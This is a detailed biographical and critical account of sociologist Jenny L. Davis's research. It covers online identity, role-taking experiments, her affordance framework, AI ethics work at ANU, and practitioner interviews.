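# Jenny L. Davis: Career and Work of a Sociologist of Technology

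## Training and early research: identity, social media and role-taking

Jenny L. Davis is an American sociologist who holds the Gertrude Conaway Vanderbilt Chair at Vanderbilt University and an honorary professorship at the Australian National University (ANU). According to her Vanderbilt profile, *Jenny Davis*, she works between social psychology and technology studies, examining how social forces enter technological systems and how those systems affect people in turn.

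Davis earned a bachelor's degree in sociology at Radford University in Virginia in 2006, then a master's degree (2008) and a doctorate at Texas A&M University. Her *CV* dates the doctorate to 2013, but *Jenny Davis*, a short Policy Forum biography from her ANU years, dates it to 2012. She began a postdoctoral year at Texas A&M's Stuart J. Hysom Social Psychology Laboratory in 2012, so she may have finished her dissertation that year and received the degree the next, but neither document confirms this. She was an assistant professor at James Madison University, also in Virginia, from 2013 to 2016, and moved to ANU in 2017.

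Her research in these years had two main strands. She studied how people build an identity online and get others to accept it, and she measured how well people of different social rank understand each other.

### Identity theory and MySpace

In identity theory, a person has several identities at once (teacher, daughter, football fan), each a set of meanings about who she is, and tries to get other people to confirm them. In her master's thesis, *Presentation of Self and the Personal Interactive Homepage*, Davis (2008) drew on two versions of the theory.

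The sociologist Sheldon Stryker ranked a person's identities by salience, meaning how readily each one comes into play, and traced salience to the strength and depth of the relationships tied to each identity. To illustrate, Davis cites an experiment by Yopyk and Prentice in which student athletes did worse on hard mathematics problems when the researchers first reminded them of their identity as athletes rather than as students.

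Peter Burke, another sociologist, studied the internal process of identity. His model is a feedback loop with four parts: a standard (what the identity means to the person), an input (how she thinks others see her), a comparison of the two, and behaviour aimed at closing any gap. A match, called verification, brings positive emotion, and a mismatch brings negative emotion. According to this model, a new teacher whose class treats her as a visitor will act more and more like a teacher until the class treats her as one.

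Davis combined this with the work of Erving Goffman, who in 1959 described social life as a performance that actor and audience negotiate. In conversation, they negotiate continuously, since listeners can question a claim as soon as someone makes it. But on MySpace, a social network site with close to 200 million accounts in September 2007, users filled in boxes for music, films, heroes and politics, chose pictures, and ranked their friends before anyone else saw the result.

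To study the difference, Davis observed the pages of the adults on her own MySpace friends list (97 people in the thesis's abstract, 96 in its methods chapter) and interviewed some of them over instant messenger. Her main proposal was a quantity she called "power to present", meaning how far a person can put across an ideal version of herself, given how much the audience can negotiate. This power is greater when the audience knows less about the person from elsewhere. Davis gave an example from her own page, where she had written that she was a big fan of classic rock. She noted that if she had said so in conversation, somebody would have asked about favourite artists and songs, and she would have run out of things to say. Comments on other people's pages also fitted the idea, since most of those that contradicted the owner's self-portrait came from friends with outside knowledge.

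Davis offered less evidence for a second claim in the thesis, that a page also changes the person who makes it. Only two participants described such an effect. One of them, Sarah, said that she tried harder to live up to her page when she ran into old schoolmates who knew her mostly through it. Most participants reported that their pages reflected who they were. Davis considered taking them at their word but preferred an explanation drawn from Goffman, that people must hide from themselves some of the work of making a self. That may be right, but it makes the claim very hard to refute, because a participant's denial is then little evidence against it. The sample was also narrow (89% white, 71% female, all Davis's own contacts), and she warned against generalising from it.

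### Identities with difficult audiences

In 2010, Davis published an article on MySpace in the journal *New Media & Society*, which won her a Texas A&M award for the best publication by a graduate student. She then studied Transabled.org, a website for people who feel that they ought to have a physical impairment, such as paralysis or a missing limb, that they do not have. Few people in their daily lives are likely to confirm this identity, and their own bodies contradict it, so an online audience that shares it can offer verification that is scarce elsewhere. Davis published two articles on the site in 2012, one on members' stories of a "ruptured self" and one on "prosuming" identity, or producing and consuming it at the same time. A third, in 2014, dealt with "morality work" among the transabled. She continued to study stigma, working with the sociologists Carla Goar and Bianca Manago on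 research about parents who face it over a child's disability or weight.

Most people online have the opposite problem of too many audiences at once. "Context collapse" happens when parents, colleagues and old friends, whom a person would normally meet separately, all see the same post. In Burke's loop, the input now comes from several groups with different expectations, and behaviour that satisfies one may unsettle another. Davis wrote about the problem with the social media theorist Nathan Jurgenson in *Information, Communication & Society* in 2014. Their title divides it into "collusions" and "collisions", words that suggest audiences merged on purpose and audiences that meet by accident. By 2016 she was explicitly connecting the two fields in a chapter called "Identity Theory in a Digital Age", for a volume on new directions in the theory.

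From 2014 to 2019 Davis co-edited Cyborgology, a blog about technology and society on the sociology site The Society Pages, and developed some of these ideas there. In a post on whether young people were leaving Facebook, she said she was no authority on what is fashionable ("I am not cool") and turned to the data, which she called "an area in which I am qualified".

### Status and role-taking

The second strand concerns role-taking, which the philosopher George Herbert Mead described in 1934. It means putting oneself in another person's position, in both thought and feeling. For example, a teacher who notices that a student is shy and makes room for her to speak is role-taking. In *Racial Differences in Women's Role-Taking Accuracy*, Love and Davis (2021) divide role-taking into perspective taking (working out what someone else thinks and feels) and empathy (sharing the feeling).

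Mead's successors built a good deal on the concept of role-taking but hardly ever measured it. Davis and Tony Love, a sociologist at the University of Kentucky and her most frequent co-author, noticed this when both were graduate students. Role-taking "was assumed, rather than measured", Davis recalled in the Australian National University's *New research offers insights into how we see the world*. They could have measured how many kinds of people someone can understand, how deeply, or how accurately. They chose accuracy because it yields a prediction that a researcher can check.

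They expected accuracy to depend on status, meaning a person's place in a social hierarchy and the esteem and expectations that come with it. Sociologists distinguish specific sources of status, such as skill at mathematics, from diffuse ones, such as race, class and gender, which matter in almost every situation. People with lower status in a relationship depend on those above them and need to foresee what those people will do, while those above have less need to. The theory also holds that a diffuse trait keeps affecting status until something in the situation shows it to be irrelevant, which makes an experiment possible. If low status produces accuracy, then giving someone a higher position, for a reason she and her partner accept, should make her less accurate.

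Love and Davis published their first test in the *American Sociological Review* as *The Effect of Status on Role-Taking Accuracy* (2014). In the first of two studies, people's ratings of their own accuracy did not correlate with their actual accuracy, which is a problem for research that relies on self-report. Women predicted their partners' behaviour better than men did, regardless of how well the partners knew each other. Love wrote in the abstract of a later grant, *The Effect of Status and Race on Role-Taking Accuracy*, that women who had never met did better than men who came to the laboratory as friends. In the second study, the researchers assigned different status to the two members of each pair. Status then accounted for the differences in accuracy, while gender and the gender mix of the pair did not.

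Love and Davis concluded that "women's intuition" comes from women's lower status and not from anything intrinsic to women. Their evidence that status matters is stronger than their evidence that gender adds nothing once status is taken into account, because they manipulated status directly but inferred the lack of a gender effect from not detecting one.

Other researchers have found mixed results. Higher social class has been associated with better scores on standard tests of reading other people. In live interaction, people whom experimenters placed in a higher position have read others less well, although problems of method put that result in doubt. *Individuals perceiving their social status as higher tend to be worse* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a study in which people who rated their own status higher were worse at perceiving emotions. The relation probably depends on how researchers define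 status and accuracy. Love and Davis's result concerns accuracy in predicting a particular partner's answers.

### The 2021 experiments on race

If gender works through status, race should work similarly. Love and Davis tested this by comparing Black and white undergraduate women at a large public university in the southern United States. Each session required both members of a pair to attend, and collecting the data took well over a year.

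Experiment 1 had 80 women in 40 same-race pairs. Half the pairs were friends and half were strangers. For the Roommate Arbitration Task, each woman sat in her own cubicle and watched two videos of actors playing roommates in a dispute. In one, two men argued over dirty dishes, loud music and control of the television. In the other, two women argued over pets, chores and visitors. After each video, she answered 15 questions about which issues mattered most, who was more at fault and whether the two should go on living together, then answered them again as she thought her partner had. To encourage effort, the researchers promised five dollars for accurate predictions, and in the end they paid everyone.

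Each question had six possible answers, so a prediction could miss by at most 5 points, and 30 predictions by at most 150. The score is

1 − d/150,

where d is the sum of all the misses. Black women averaged 0.839 and white women 0.807. Turned back into errors, that is about 24 points for Black women and 29 for white women over the 30 questions, or a difference of roughly one sixth of a point per question.

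| Group in Experiment 1 | Mean score | Total error (of 150) |
|---|---|---|
| White strangers | 0.789 | 31.7 |
| Black strangers | 0.818 | 27.4 |
| White friends | 0.824 | 26.4 |
| Black friends | 0.860 | 21.0 |

The gap between Black and white women is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but even someone who picked answers at random would score between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on her partner's answers. The gap is a little under half a standard deviation, which is fairly large for a laboratory study. Black women paired with strangers also scored close to white women paired with friends. Love and Davis take this to mean that Black women's accuracy made up for the advantage that white women gained from friendship.

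The statistical support is weaker. The effect of race has a p-value of 0.05, so a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twenty if race made no difference. The analysis also treats the 80 women as independent cases, although they came in pairs and predicted each other. Two women who think alike can both score well by assuming that the other agrees with them, and an analysis that allowed for pairing might put the result on either side of the usual significance threshold. The task also does not measure feeling directly, and Love and Davis say they assume that accurate prediction involves both thought and emotion. Experiment 1 is therefore suggestive evidence, from one campus, that Black women predict a same-race partner's opinions somewhat better than white women do.

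Experiment 2 was meant to show that status explains the gap. It paired 160 women with strangers, and half of the 80 pairs were mixed-race. Each pair ran a pretend grocery store for 30 minutes. One woman, the supervisor, had a pleasant office, made decisions and was promised higher pay. The other, the employee, sorted coupons in an open room and was evaluated by the supervisor. The researchers assigned the roles at random but told both women that the roles reflected their job histories, so that the ranking would seem legitimate. A joint exercise in ranking ways to reduce shoplifting confirmed that supervisors had more influence. All the women then did the roommate task.

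Employees averaged 0.798 in role-taking and supervisors 0.775, a significant difference (p = 0.03). The effect of race was not significant (p = 0.22), and Love and Davis concluded that a modest change of status had equalised role-taking between white and Black women.

The second step does not follow. A non-significant result means that the data could not rule out zero, but they could not rule out a wide range of other values either. Black women still scored higher in Experiment 2, by about 2 points of error. The published statistics imply a 95% interval for that gap from about 1 point in white women's favour to 5 points in Black women's, which just includes the 4.8-point gap from Experiment 1. Showing that the intervention shrank the gap would require comparing the gaps in the two experiments, a test the paper does not report. They differ by only about one standard error, which could easily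 be due to chance. The results for mixed-race pairs also fit the conclusion poorly. Black women with a white partner scored 0.748 as supervisors and 0.747 as employees, so a position of authority made no visible difference to their scores.

The means of the four same-race groups in Experiment 2 equal the four group means of Experiment 1 to four decimal places, with supervisors matching strangers and employees matching friends. Yet the paper describes the samples as entirely separate, and the journal's page for Love and Davis shows no correction. Those four means enter the overall averages for supervisors and employees, so Experiment 2 cannot be used as evidence either way until the match is explained.

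This leaves the 2014 study as the main support for the idea that status drives accuracy, and it means that Davis's public claims in 2021 went beyond the evidence. In the Australian National University article, she concluded that Black women and other minority groups have acquired a skill over a lifetime: "They are good at role-taking, and this makes them good at leadership." She also concluded that white partners improve when they work under a woman of colour. The experiments did not measure leadership, included no minority group other than Black women, and did not test the same white women before and after.

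The first lesson is also hard to reconcile with the theory. If people read others well because they are low in the hierarchy, promotion should make them worse at it, as Love and Davis predicted for their supervisors. Their distinction between ability and propensity could resolve this conflict. They argue that nearly everyone can take another's role, and that status governs how inclined a person is to do it. A Black woman who becomes a manager might then keep the skill but have less need to use it. An employer who wanted the benefit would then have to give her, and everyone else in charge, some other reason to pay attention. Half an hour in a simulated grocery store is too short to show whether people stay as accurate after a promotion at work. Davis later used the concept of role-taking in studies of AI systems and robots.

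## The move to Australia and a theory of how technologies shape action, 2016–2023

Davis joined ANU's School of Sociology as a lecturer in 2017. She became a senior lecturer in 2020 and an associate professor in 2022, and left for Vanderbilt in 2024. Her CV lists ANU courses on public sociology, self and society, and online research methods. It also lists a university grant of $449,000 for her role-taking research from 2018 to 2023. From 2018 she was deputy director of Humanising Machine Intelligence, the university's research programme on the ethics and design of AI.

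Davis began the work that made her known in technology studies before she moved to Australia. It concerns affordance, which is how the features of a technology shape but do not determine what people do with it and what happens as a result.

### From Gibson to Davis and Chouinard

The psychologist James Gibson, who had studied how Second World War pilots dealt with their aircraft, used "affordance" to mean what an environment offers an animal, for good or ill. He insisted on measuring affordances relative to the animal, so the same stairs afford climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Donald Norman brought the word into design in 1988 with *The Design of Everyday Things*, which made designers responsible for showing people how to use an object. He later distinguished between what an object can do and what its users can see that it does.

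After 2000, many digital media researchers began using the word "affordance". In the interview *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis told Kevin Laddapong that the word appeals because it offers a balance between technological determinism, the view that technologies determine behaviour, and radical constructivism, the view that a technology is whatever people make of it.

Davis's own version started in a classroom discussion, which she described in a February 2015 Cyborgology post on The Society Pages. A student had asked how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope around a property, since both keep people off. The class decided that the fence tells people to stay off, while the rope asks politely. Davis proposed four terms for such differences: request, demand, allow and encourage. Two comments under the post anticipated much of what followed. Nathan Jurgenson, her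 co-author on context collapse, asked for whom a request is a request and not a demand. Another reader asked whether any objective standard could determine an affordance's category.

She worked out the full model with James Chouinard, with whom she had earlier written about supportive housing. In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) found three faults in the way researchers used the concept. Many did not define it or defined it in conflicting ways. Many also wrote as if an object either affords an action or does not, although a staircase, for example, can be easy, hard or impossible to climb. And they tended to write as if everyone encountered the object in the same way.

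To address the first fault, Davis and Chouinard adopted a definition by Evans and colleagues, who placed affordances between features and outcomes and required them to vary by degree. For example, a phone's camera is a feature, and a video of a concert is an outcome. The affordance is how readily the camera lets a particular person make the video. To address the other two faults, they built a two-part model in which "mechanisms" describe degree and "conditions" describe differences between people and situations.

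### The mechanisms

| Mechanism | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The object pushes people towards an action but leaves a way round it | A speed bump makes fast driving uncomfortable but possible |
| Demand | People cannot use the object without taking the action | A web form will not go through until the user fills in the starred fields |
| Encourage | The object makes an action easy and appealing | "Like" and "Share" buttons on a social network |
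| Discourage | The action is possible but takes a deliberate effort | A useful setting lies several clicks deep in a menu |
| Refuse | The object makes the action unavailable | A car will not lock while the key is in the ignition and the engine is running |
| Allow | The action is possible, and the object is indifferent to it | A form accepts answers in any typeface |

The verbs are metaphors. A speed bump wants nothing, but the engineers who put it there want slower traffic.

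Requests and demands are pressures that an object puts on a person. Encouraging, discouraging and refusing are an object's responses to what a person already wants to do. Allowing can apply in either direction. A feature often fits two of these categories, because an object that demands one thing refuses everything else. A required phone number field, for example, demands the number and refuses to let anyone without a phone continue.

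Even a demand is not absolute in this model. Owners "jailbreak" phones that a manufacturer has locked to one network, and a car's ignition only discourages, rather than refuses, a thief who can rewire it. Davis and Chouinard therefore treat the six terms as reference points on a continuum.

### The conditions

Perception is what a person knows about the object. Google's email service long had a feature for unsending messages, but it was in an advanced settings menu, and neither Davis nor Chouinard knew about it. In their terms, Google allowed other people to unsend mail but refused the two of them.

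Dexterity is the physical and mental ability to use the object. A wheelchair user knows what stairs are for, but the stairs still refuse her access to the next floor. Davis and Chouinard adapted perception and dexterity from earlier work by McGrenere and Ho, and added cultural and institutional legitimacy, the support a person has from norms, laws and organisations. A car encourages a licensed driver to drive and at least discourages an unlicensed one. Norms can have this effect without any law. Davis and Chouinard note that many American women born before the 1950s never learned to drive, although they were legally free to and knew what a car was for.

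An invented example, an online application for housing benefit, can illustrate the whole model. The form has starred fields for a current address and a scan of an identity card, and an unstarred field for a phone number. A large button reads "Apply online", and a link to a paper version is at the bottom of a help page. The site is available at all hours. One applicant is an office worker who has just lost her job and has a laptop, a lease and a valid identity card. The other is a man who sleeps in his car and has an old phone and a valid identity card.

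For the woman, the form demands an address and a scan, which take her two minutes. It requests her phone number, which she leaves out. The button encourages her to apply online, the hard-to-find link discourages her from applying on paper, and the site allows her to apply at midnight. It would refuse her application only if she skipped a starred field.

The man differs from her first in perception. He does not know that the paper version exists, so the site refuses it to him, and he does not know what the stars mean, so he takes the request for a phone number as a demand. He also differs in dexterity. He fails twice to scan a card with his phone, so the button encourages him much less than it does her. The last difference is legitimacy. The form demands an address that he does not have, and the agency refuses his application because it recognises only claimants with an address.

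The three conditions also call for different remedies. A better layout would fix the problems with the link and the stars, and someone at the public library could help with the scan. But the man can't get past the address field unless the agency changes its rule, even if the page is redesigned.

### Power, and the middle path

Davis developed the model into a book, *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), which MIT Press reissued in paperback in 2025. The book mainly adds an account of politics and power. Davis told Laddapong that she starts from the assumption that technologies embody human values and affect social relations. Analysts should therefore ask whose interests a technology represents and which social patterns it reproduces. The article with Chouinard illustrates this approach with an older example, low bridges over a road that refuse buses and allow cars. Whatever the builders intended,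 the bridges discourage people who depend on public transport from reaching places beyond them.

Kozlowska (2021), in a summary of *How Artifacts Afford*, quotes Davis's warning that "if left unchecked, technologies will arc toward privilege and normality." This can happen without malice. The housing form's designers pictured an applicant with an address, probably because they all had one.

In the book, Davis contrasts her position with two earlier approaches. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan held that media shape people without their noticing. Actor-network theory, associated with Bruno Latour, counts objects as well as people among the actors in any event, so responsibility for a shooting belongs to both the gun and the person. In her 2015 post, Davis agreed with both approaches that objects have real effects, but she also agreed with critics who found both deterministic, since people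 make these objects and can work around them. Her alternative, according to the abstract of *How Artifacts Afford*, treats technology as "materialized action". On this view, a bridge or a form has real effects, but they come from things that people did and could have done differently.

This position is sensible, but its definitions partly protect it from being disproved. If an affordance must vary by degree, and persistent people can get around even a demand, then no observation could show that a technology determines behaviour. The role-taking experiments tested a prediction, but the mechanisms and conditions framework is a vocabulary for describing cases and makes no predictions. Researchers could derive some from it, for instance by measuring how many users comply with a supposed request and how much effort the others need to avoid it.

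Analysts also cannot use the vocabulary to determine whether a refusal is wrong. An ignition lock with a breathalyser refuses drunk drivers, and few people object. Analysts can use the framework to show that a form shuts out people without an address, but they need other grounds to judge that it should not. Davis acknowledges this by presenting the concern with power as an assumption added to the framework, not a result of it.

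The book pairs the framework with existing methods for putting it into practice. In the walkthrough method, an analyst goes through an app in stages, from registration through everyday use to closing the account, and notes what users are expected to do at each stage. In values reflection, analysts identify the values that designers built in, knowingly or not, and compare them with those of the people affected. Critical technocultural discourse analysis examines an interface from the standpoint of its designers and of different groups of users, especially marginalised ones. Kozlowska, a sociologist then on Microsoft's ethics team, recommends the framework to AI developers partly on commercial grounds. She expects it to save time overall and attract more users to products, but gives no evidence for either.

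### Machine learning

Machine learning software infers its rules from data instead of having them written by hand. Kozlowska argues that it particularly needs this kind of analysis because its outputs change as it learns and even experts often struggle to interpret them.

In 2022 Davis presented the argument to machine learning researchers as one of eight keynote speakers at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major conference in the field. The other speakers included researchers from Google Brain and DeepMind (ICLR, 2022). In her talk, *'Affordances' for Machine Learning* (2022), she used one example both to criticise a system and to imagine how people might remake it. She then published a paper with the same title at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, with cases from work, policing and housing justice (Davis, 2023).

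The paper addresses what AI ethicists call the principles-to-practice gap, in which careful codes of ethics lose their influence as products are developed. Davis proposes replacing general commitments with specific ones. A statement of what a system encourages, discourages and refuses, and for whom, is easier to check than the claim "Our system is fair." She suggested to Laddapong that developers could specify how a system will encourage autonomy and equity, and identify the groups to whom it refuses them. In a 2025 paper with Lorenn Ruster, Davis reconsidered whether the principles-to-practice gap exists.

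A second invented example, a program that scores prospective tenants for landlords, shows how technical choices become social ones under this analysis. Suppose the developers display each applicant's score, colour everything under 600 red, and sort the list with the highest scores first. None of this forces a landlord to reject anyone, but the colour encourages rejection and the sorting discourages a busy landlord from reading to the end. If the program also requires a written reason for accepting a "red" applicant but none for turning one down, accepting the applicant takes more work. An applicant whose low score comes from somebody else's eviction record is refused, and she cannot contest the score if nobody tells her it exists. The developers could change all of these features without changing the statistical model.

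The example also shows a limitation of the framework. Davis and Chouinard built it around people who use objects, and perception and dexterity are mainly about knowing and handling a thing. The tenant never handles the scoring program. Davis's definition still covers her, because it includes what technologies do to people as well as what people do with them. But the analysis of her case has to rely mostly on legitimacy, the broadest and least precise of the three conditions.

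### How others have used it

Researchers on AI interfaces have adopted the framework mostly because it accounts for differences among users. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (2024) applies it to the display of AI-generated content, to explanations and performance figures, and to the features people use to interact with a system. Its conditions include users' technical literacy and whether they are working under pressure. *Constraining Participation* (2024) applies the framework to the features that let chatbot users give feedback on answers. Companies can use this feedback to train later models. People with limited digital literacy or access may give less feedback and so have less influence on those models.

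Fazelpour and Magnani (2025), in *Aspirational Affordances of AI*, extend the idea from actions to imagination by studying how AI-generated images and stories affect what people think they could become. Evaluators usually measure only a system's outputs, for example by counting how often it links a group with a stereotype. Fazelpour and Magnani cite research in which such counts did not reliably predict what people came to believe, and they use Davis's question, "for whom and under what circumstances", to argue for studying the audience as well.

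They also separate an affordance from a person's perception of it, and both from the decision to act on it. Davis and Chouinard merge the first two when they write that Google refused them the unsend feature, which worked but which they had not noticed. Their wording captures the experience of the user, for whom an unknown feature might as well not exist. But "refuse" then covers both features that are unavailable and features that are available but unnoticed. An analyst has to record the condition along with the verb to distinguish the two cases.

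### Can analysts tell the categories apart?

Davis and Chouinard accepted much of the 2015 reader's worry about an objective standard. They wrote that the boundaries between mechanisms are porous, that people may reasonably read the same feature differently, and that the six terms are a theoretical scaffold, not a fact about the world. This concession does little harm when the terms only help a designer to think, but it matters more when a conclusion depends on choosing the right term.

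*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), which Davis co-authored, applies the model to a policy document. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tracks AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Coggins and colleagues compared the document with a list of 24 categories of AI risk and found that it prioritizes evaluating three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. They then examined how the document shapes the actions of OpenAI's chief executive, its internal Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its board. They concluded that it requests some evaluations but demands none, encourages the release of systems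 with "medium" capabilities for severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

Some of these labels are hard to defend. Coggins and colleagues argue that the document demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". That reasoning would apply to almost any written rule, yet Davis and Chouinard had classed Facebook's minimum age as a demand, although a child can evade it by lying. Coggins and colleagues also find a refusal in the PDF, which denies the advisory group any power to block the chief executive. It is not clear why a document that can refuse could never demand.

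"Encourages" is doubtful too. The evidence is that OpenAI dropped the labels "low" and "medium" because they had played no part in its operations. Under the 2016 definitions, a policy that attaches no consequences to a medium rating is indifferent to it, so the correct verb is "allow". The study's example, the release of OpenAI's o1 model after a medium rating, predates the April 2025 document. Coggins and colleagues also say the chief executive co-leads the board committee, but they cite the 2024 announcement of its founding, which cannot show who led it a year later.

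Their finding about the chief executive is better supported. The document states that OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations and can decide without the group, and that the board may reverse those decisions. A careful reader could have found this without the framework, although the framework's "for whom" question is a good reason to look at each decision-maker separately. Coggins and colleagues report no test of whether two analysts working independently would choose the same verbs for the same document. Such a test would be easy to run and would help answer the question that Davis's reader asked in 2015.

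## Humanising Machine Intelligence and studies of AI in practice, 2018–2025

While developing her account of affordances at ANU, Davis also studied the people who build AI and the people who have to deal with it. She did much of this work in the Humanising Machine Intelligence programme (HMI).

### The programme and its people

On its programme page, ANU describes the aim of *Humanising Machine Intelligence* as "morally defensible machine intelligence". An AI system learns from data that people select and pursues goals that people set, so it cannot be morally neutral, and its makers should choose its values deliberately. ANU referred to "Australian values" in its launch notice, but Seth Lazar, the philosopher who led the programme, said he was not presupposing what those values were. He argued that because Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements democratically,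 the values in AI systems should have democratic legitimacy too.

According to an ANU recruitment notice from 2020, HMI began in 2019 and had ten chief investigators, nine research fellows and three doctoral students. They came from philosophy, computer science, political science, sociology and law, and worked on four themes: the use of AI in governing, personalisation, the design of moral constraints into autonomous systems, and interaction between people and AI. They planned to study existing systems, then answer the philosophical questions these raised, before designing anything. Under personalisation, for example, members studied how YouTube's recommendations funnel people towards more extreme political views, and asked what a fair distribution of attention would be when algorithms control it.

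The theme closest to Davis's field was interaction. HMI's members argued that even a morally perfect system could have bad results if its designers ignored how people react to it. They also asked whether people have a "moral skill" that relying on machines might weaken. From 2021 to 2023, Davis held a $234,000 grant on moral skill and AI from the Templeton World Charity Foundation, with Lazar, the philosophers Claire Benn and Colin Klein, and the international relations scholar Toni Erskine.

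In her CV, Davis lists herself as a chief investigator on the main HMI grant, alongside Lazar, Erskine, Klein, the philosopher Katie Steele and the computer scientists Lexing Xie, Hanna Kurniawati and Sylvie Thiébaux. The ANU School of Philosophy named Lazar as project leader at the launch, but Xie was directing HMI by April 2023, according to a speaker's biography from UT Austin (2023). Davis became deputy director for social science in 2021, three years after the grant began, and held the post until 2024.

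The CV lists the grant as $5.5 million without naming the currency. The amount is almost certainly in Australian dollars, because the money came from the university's Grand Challenges scheme and OpenGov Asia reported the yearly funding as more than 1.5 million Australian dollars.

Davis had two other large grants for related work. A Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) from the Australian Research Council gave her $359,000 from 2019 to 2023 to study the social dynamics of digital design and how to build "an ethics-based industry". The council and the insurer IAG provided the second grant, about $1 million from 2022 to 2025, for a project on socially responsible insurance in the age of AI. The other investigators were Lazar, Damian Clifford, Chris Dolman, Tiberio Caetano and Kimberlee Weatherall. HMI had already named insurance pricing as a problem to take up with companies. An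 insurer with more data can match each customer's price more closely to the risk, but some customers may then be unable to afford cover.

### Whom AI practitioners hold responsible

In *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (Orr and Davis, 2020), Davis and Will Orr, her former honours student at ANU, asked where people who develop AI think the responsibility for its effects lies. They began with a case where the answer was unusually clear. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on AI for military drones, and the project stopped.

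Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, seven each from universities, the public sector and private companies. About 75% were men and about 85% were white. Their projects included government chatbots, self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. The interviews lasted 48 minutes on average. Orr and Davis left ethics undefined because they wanted to find out what the participants meant by it.

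All 21 participants regarded ethics as a critical part of their work, but they spread the responsibility for it widely. They assigned some of it to the legislators, employers and clients who had set the terms before they started. A public-sector participant said that organisations first ask whether a use of data is legal, and treat whether it is ethical as "nice to think about". Another called their company "highly, highly ethical" and credited its motto, but could not remember what all the letters of the motto stood for. A third, from the private sector, described managers who tell data scientists to maximise profit or clicks and give them no moral guidance until the company finds its adverts on a neo-Nazi site.

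The practitioners kept some responsibility for themselves because they understood the technology and their clients usually did not. One academic said there is always someone "telling you what to do, not how to do it". A private-sector participant reported that clients never raise accountability because they don't know enough about algorithms to ask. Practitioners are therefore left to make many decisions alone, sometimes for mundane reasons. One admitted to choosing a quick improvement over a thorough one because "I have only got the afternoon".

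Once a product was in use, participants shifted responsibility to its users and to the system itself. One compared AI developers to gun makers, who supply the gun but do not fire it. Another imagined defending a medical system after a patient's death by arguing that the safety analysis had been sound, the case had been very complicated, and accidents happen. Others were less comfortable with this. The public-sector participant worried that designers who try to build systems that do better than people may later discover they have made things worse.

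Orr and Davis call the practitioners "constrained autonomous agents". The people who set a project's goals lack the knowledge to supervise the work, and those who have the knowledge have little say over the goals. This is the study's most useful finding, because it explains how a harmful choice can go unnoticed when a client does not know the choice exists and a developer regards it as a technical detail.

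Davis later worked on Smallset Timelines, a tool that makes some of these choices visible by documenting how analysts clean and alter a dataset before they use it. She published a paper on it in 2022 with Lydia Lucchesi, Petra Kuhnert and Xie. The software draws the changes as a kind of cartoon strip, so that someone who did not write the code can see, for example, that the analyst deleted every record with a missing address.

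### What 21 interviews can show

A sample of 21 is large enough to discover views but too small to measure how common they are. If one practitioner in ten holds some view, and the researchers choose 21 at random, the chance of including at least one person who holds it is

1 − 0.9²¹ ≈ 0.89.

With only the seven people from a single sector, the chance falls to about 52%. So the study probably captures most of the common ways Australian practitioners assign responsibility, but it could easily miss a view particular to one sector. All 21 agreed that ethics is critical, but this does not mean that everyone in the field agrees. Even in a random sample, all 21 could agree while about 13% of practitioners disagreed. This sample was not random, and as Orr and Davis acknowledge, people who agree to take part in research on ethics probably differ from those who refuse.

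The published evidence is also uneven across the three sectors. Orr and Davis quote or describe six of the seven participants from companies, four of the seven academics and only one of the seven from the public sector, whom they quote four times. They present the mix of sectors as an advantage over earlier studies, but the article includes too little from government developers to compare them with the rest.

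Interviews also show what people say about their work, which may differ from what they do. Many participants were reluctant to discuss particular systems, for legal or professional reasons. A developer who says the client decides could be describing the job accurately or making an excuse, and an interviewer has little way of telling which. Observing a project from the first meeting to release would help.

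Orr and Davis go further than their data when they conclude that AI ethics is not the business of any single party. The interviews show that practitioners spread responsibility among different parties, but not that they are right to do so. A chief executive who orders a team to maximise clicks may be mainly responsible for the result, whatever the team believes. The study's theory supports this reading. Orr and Davis start from "materialized action", the view of technology in Davis's book, and credit the psychologist Ernst Schraube with its premise that people remain responsible. They point out that the gun maker's argument contradicts this premise. They conclude that their findings support Schraube's approach, although several participants assigned responsibility to machines.

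They also warn at the start that norms of accountability can turn into "webs of deflection", in which everyone treats problems as someone else's. Much of what they found fits that description. In the conclusion, they call the flexibility of AI ethics useful because people can make adjustments when a system goes wrong, but that is true only if someone is responsible for making them.

One academic participant was concerned that companies pay for some research, so researchers have to look carefully at the funding conditions and at how the sponsor will use the results. Davis's later insurance project, with IAG as a funder, is this kind of arrangement. The funding is a reason to check who could decide what the researchers studied and published, though it is not evidence that the research was biased.

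### Experts and the decision to use force

In *Elevating Humanism in High-Stakes Automation*, a 2024 article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*, Davis argued for keeping experts involved when governments use AI in deciding whether to resort to military force, a decision that comes before any choice of targets or weapons. In 2025 she contributed to a submission, led by Erskine and Steven Miller, that made policy recommendations on the subject to the United Nations Secretary-General.

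The usual safeguard for automated decisions is a "human in the loop", a person who must approve what the system recommends. Davis's phrase, "experts-in-the-loop", sets a higher standard. If a system misclassifies a country's routine military exercise as preparation for an attack, a specialist on that army might notice the mistake, while an official who knows nothing about the country could approve the forecast but would not know enough to see the error.

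Her interviews with Orr suggest a difficulty with this remedy. The AI practitioners were experts in the loop, but they deferred to the clients who set the goals. An expert on the hypothetical army would need the authority to delay the decision, or at least a guarantee that the head of government would hear the objection. HMI's question about moral skill raises a second difficulty. Experts who rely on a system for years may get worse at judging without it, so a government would have to give them regular practice at making their own assessments before consulting it.

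### Role-taking with AI and robots

Davis also extended her research on role-taking (putting oneself in another's position) from human partners to machines. She published *Gender Dynamics in Human-AI Role-Taking* in 2022 with Daniel Shank, Tony Love, Courtney Stefanik and Abigail Wilson. It was the lead article in its issue of the journal *Advances in Group Processes*. Her 2023 study with the roboticist Damith Herath, Love and four others examined robotic form and social connection. Its title describes it as exploratory, which is a reason to treat its results as hypotheses to test in a larger study.

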